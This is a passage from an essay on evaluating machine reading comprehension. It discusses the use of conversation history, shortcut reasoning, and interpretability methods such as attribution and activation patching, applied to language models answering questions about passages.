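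Some of these failures depended on the instructions. When the prompt included an instruction to indicate if there wasn't enough information, GPT-3 correctly handled all the questions with false premises or missing information. But it also gave no speculative answer to most "what if" questions, and sometimes answered that information was missing when it wasn't. Its score on McCarthy's questions fell from 21 to 19. A wrong answer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so we can't infer much about the models of 2026 from its failures.

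### Whether using the conversation counts as reading

All these accounts of comprehension are about reading a text. In a conversation, a reader also has the earlier questions and answers, and there is a good case that using them heavily is part of understanding. The computer scientist Terry Winograd (1973) argued that people always use what came before to interpret what comes next, and that much of the structure of language depends on this. A listener who ignored the conversation and searched the whole passage again for each question would be worse at the task.

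The same argument applies even to looking near the previous answer, since related information usually appears close together in a text. Someone who has just found "Priya" and is asked "Who else?" will probably look at the next few words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that people deliberately skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even good students. It seems unfair to call the same habit a failure of comprehension only when a machine does it.

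Partial information can also support real reasoning. Balepur and colleagues gave models multiple-choice tests without the questions and looked at cases where a model's written reasoning included a guess at the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time when the model then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Inferring a question from its possible answers is a skill, though not the one the test was meant to measure. Similarly, a reader model could use the position of the previous answer to infer what the conversation is about.

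But using the conversation history to decide where to look is different from using it to decide the answer. Suppose the passage says "Priya ran the till that Tom had bought, and Samuel carried the trays." A person who skims ahead from "Priya" meets Tom first, notices that he only bought the till, and moves on to Samuel. The previous answer guides the search, but the person still checks each name against the question. A system that returns "Tom" has skipped that check.

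On this view, a system can legitimately use the conversation history as long as that use depends on the earlier answers being true and relevant. If an earlier answer contradicts the passage, the system should stop relying on it, and if the topic changes, the system should look elsewhere. The crossed design tests the first requirement, and questions that return to an earlier topic test the second. A system can therefore pass both tests while using the history a great deal.

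This standard shouldn't require a perfect score under every edit, because people's scores also fell when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' third condition allows for this reasonably well, since it covers only changes that wouldn't trouble a competent person. Applying it requires human scores on the edited conversations as well as the originals.

Exclusion is harder to judge in a case from McCarthy's memo, which shows that a good reader sometimes rules out possibilities the text leaves open. A reader of the robbery story will say that nobody except Mr. Hug and the robbers was there during the attack. The story doesn't state this, and adding a bystander wouldn't contradict it. McCarthy thought readers apply Occam's razor, assuming no more people than the story requires.

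In the village-show passage without a guarantee, the same principle lets a reader assume that Ines, Omar and Ruth were the only entrants. It doesn't rule out a second prize for Ines, because that would add no new person. "Probably Ruth" might be a fair answer, and a scorer should treat it differently from a confident "Ruth". The assumption should rest on how people tell stories, not merely on two names having already been used as answers.

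### Evidence from inside the model

If comprehension depends partly on how a system reaches its answer, it makes sense to examine that process. One approach, attribution, estimates how much each input word contributed to an answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried two versions, occlusion and integrated gradients. Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the answer's score changes. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the score is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word.

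Integrated gradients and occlusion gave conflicting results on comparison questions. The researchers measured how often a model's correct answers came with extra weight on words like "earlier". The figure was 34% for RoBERTa-large and 86% for the smallest BERT model under integrated gradients, but 67% and 16% under occlusion. At least one method must be a poor guide to what the models were doing. Extra weight on the expected word may also sometimes be a bad sign, since the smallest model did well on a few common comparison words and badly on the others.

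Patching gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used it to study how language models look up facts in a list. One input contained these facts and asked what Tim loves:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea.

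The other list began "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie", and the question was what Ann loves. The researchers copied the model's activity from just before it retrieved the answer to this second question into the run on the first list. The new output depends on what that activity represents:

| What the copied activity represents | Output on the first list |
|---|---|
| The position of the fact (second in the list) | Jam |
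| The person in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| The answer itself (pie) | Pie |

All three factors appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 facts, position had the most influence at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the outputs in the middle, where the other two factors mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted the models' outputs with 95% agreement.

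Using position isn't necessarily a shortcut. These models use the question to find the right position and then retrieve what is there, whereas the QuAC readers used the position of the *previous* answer, which doesn't depend on the current question. An internal signal for position could be part of either method, so a researcher has to find out what determines it. The lists in this study followed simple templates and involved no conversation.

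In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) applied patching to short passages. To study answers from the passage, they changed a known fact in it, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York. To make models answer from memory, they replaced the answer in the passage with something meaningless, such as a dash. The two kinds of answer relied on largely different parts of the models. About ten attention heads were enough to account for answers from the passage, while answers from memory involved more than 30.

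One of those heads reliably pointed to the words in the passage that an answer came from. But such heads still pointed strongly to the answer's place in the passage when the model answered from memory, so attention to the right words does not prove that the model used them. A passage with a dash in place of a city is also unusual, so some of the activity that the researchers linked to memory could be a reaction to the damaged text.

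Information can also be present inside a model without having much effect on its output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined an internal feature that indicated whether a particular name played a certain role in a sentence. After the researchers reworded the prompts, the feature still distinguished the two cases perfectly, but removing it changed the output less. A monitor could still use the feature to detect the name, but its accuracy doesn't show that the model's answer depended on the feature as much as before.

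Interventions need controls, just as edited passages do. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that models could detect some artificial disturbances to their internal activity. As a control, the researchers also asked easy comprehension questions, such as what a text was about, and used only disturbances under which the models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. Without such a check, a wrong answer might only mean that the intervention had damaged the model's ability to answer anything.
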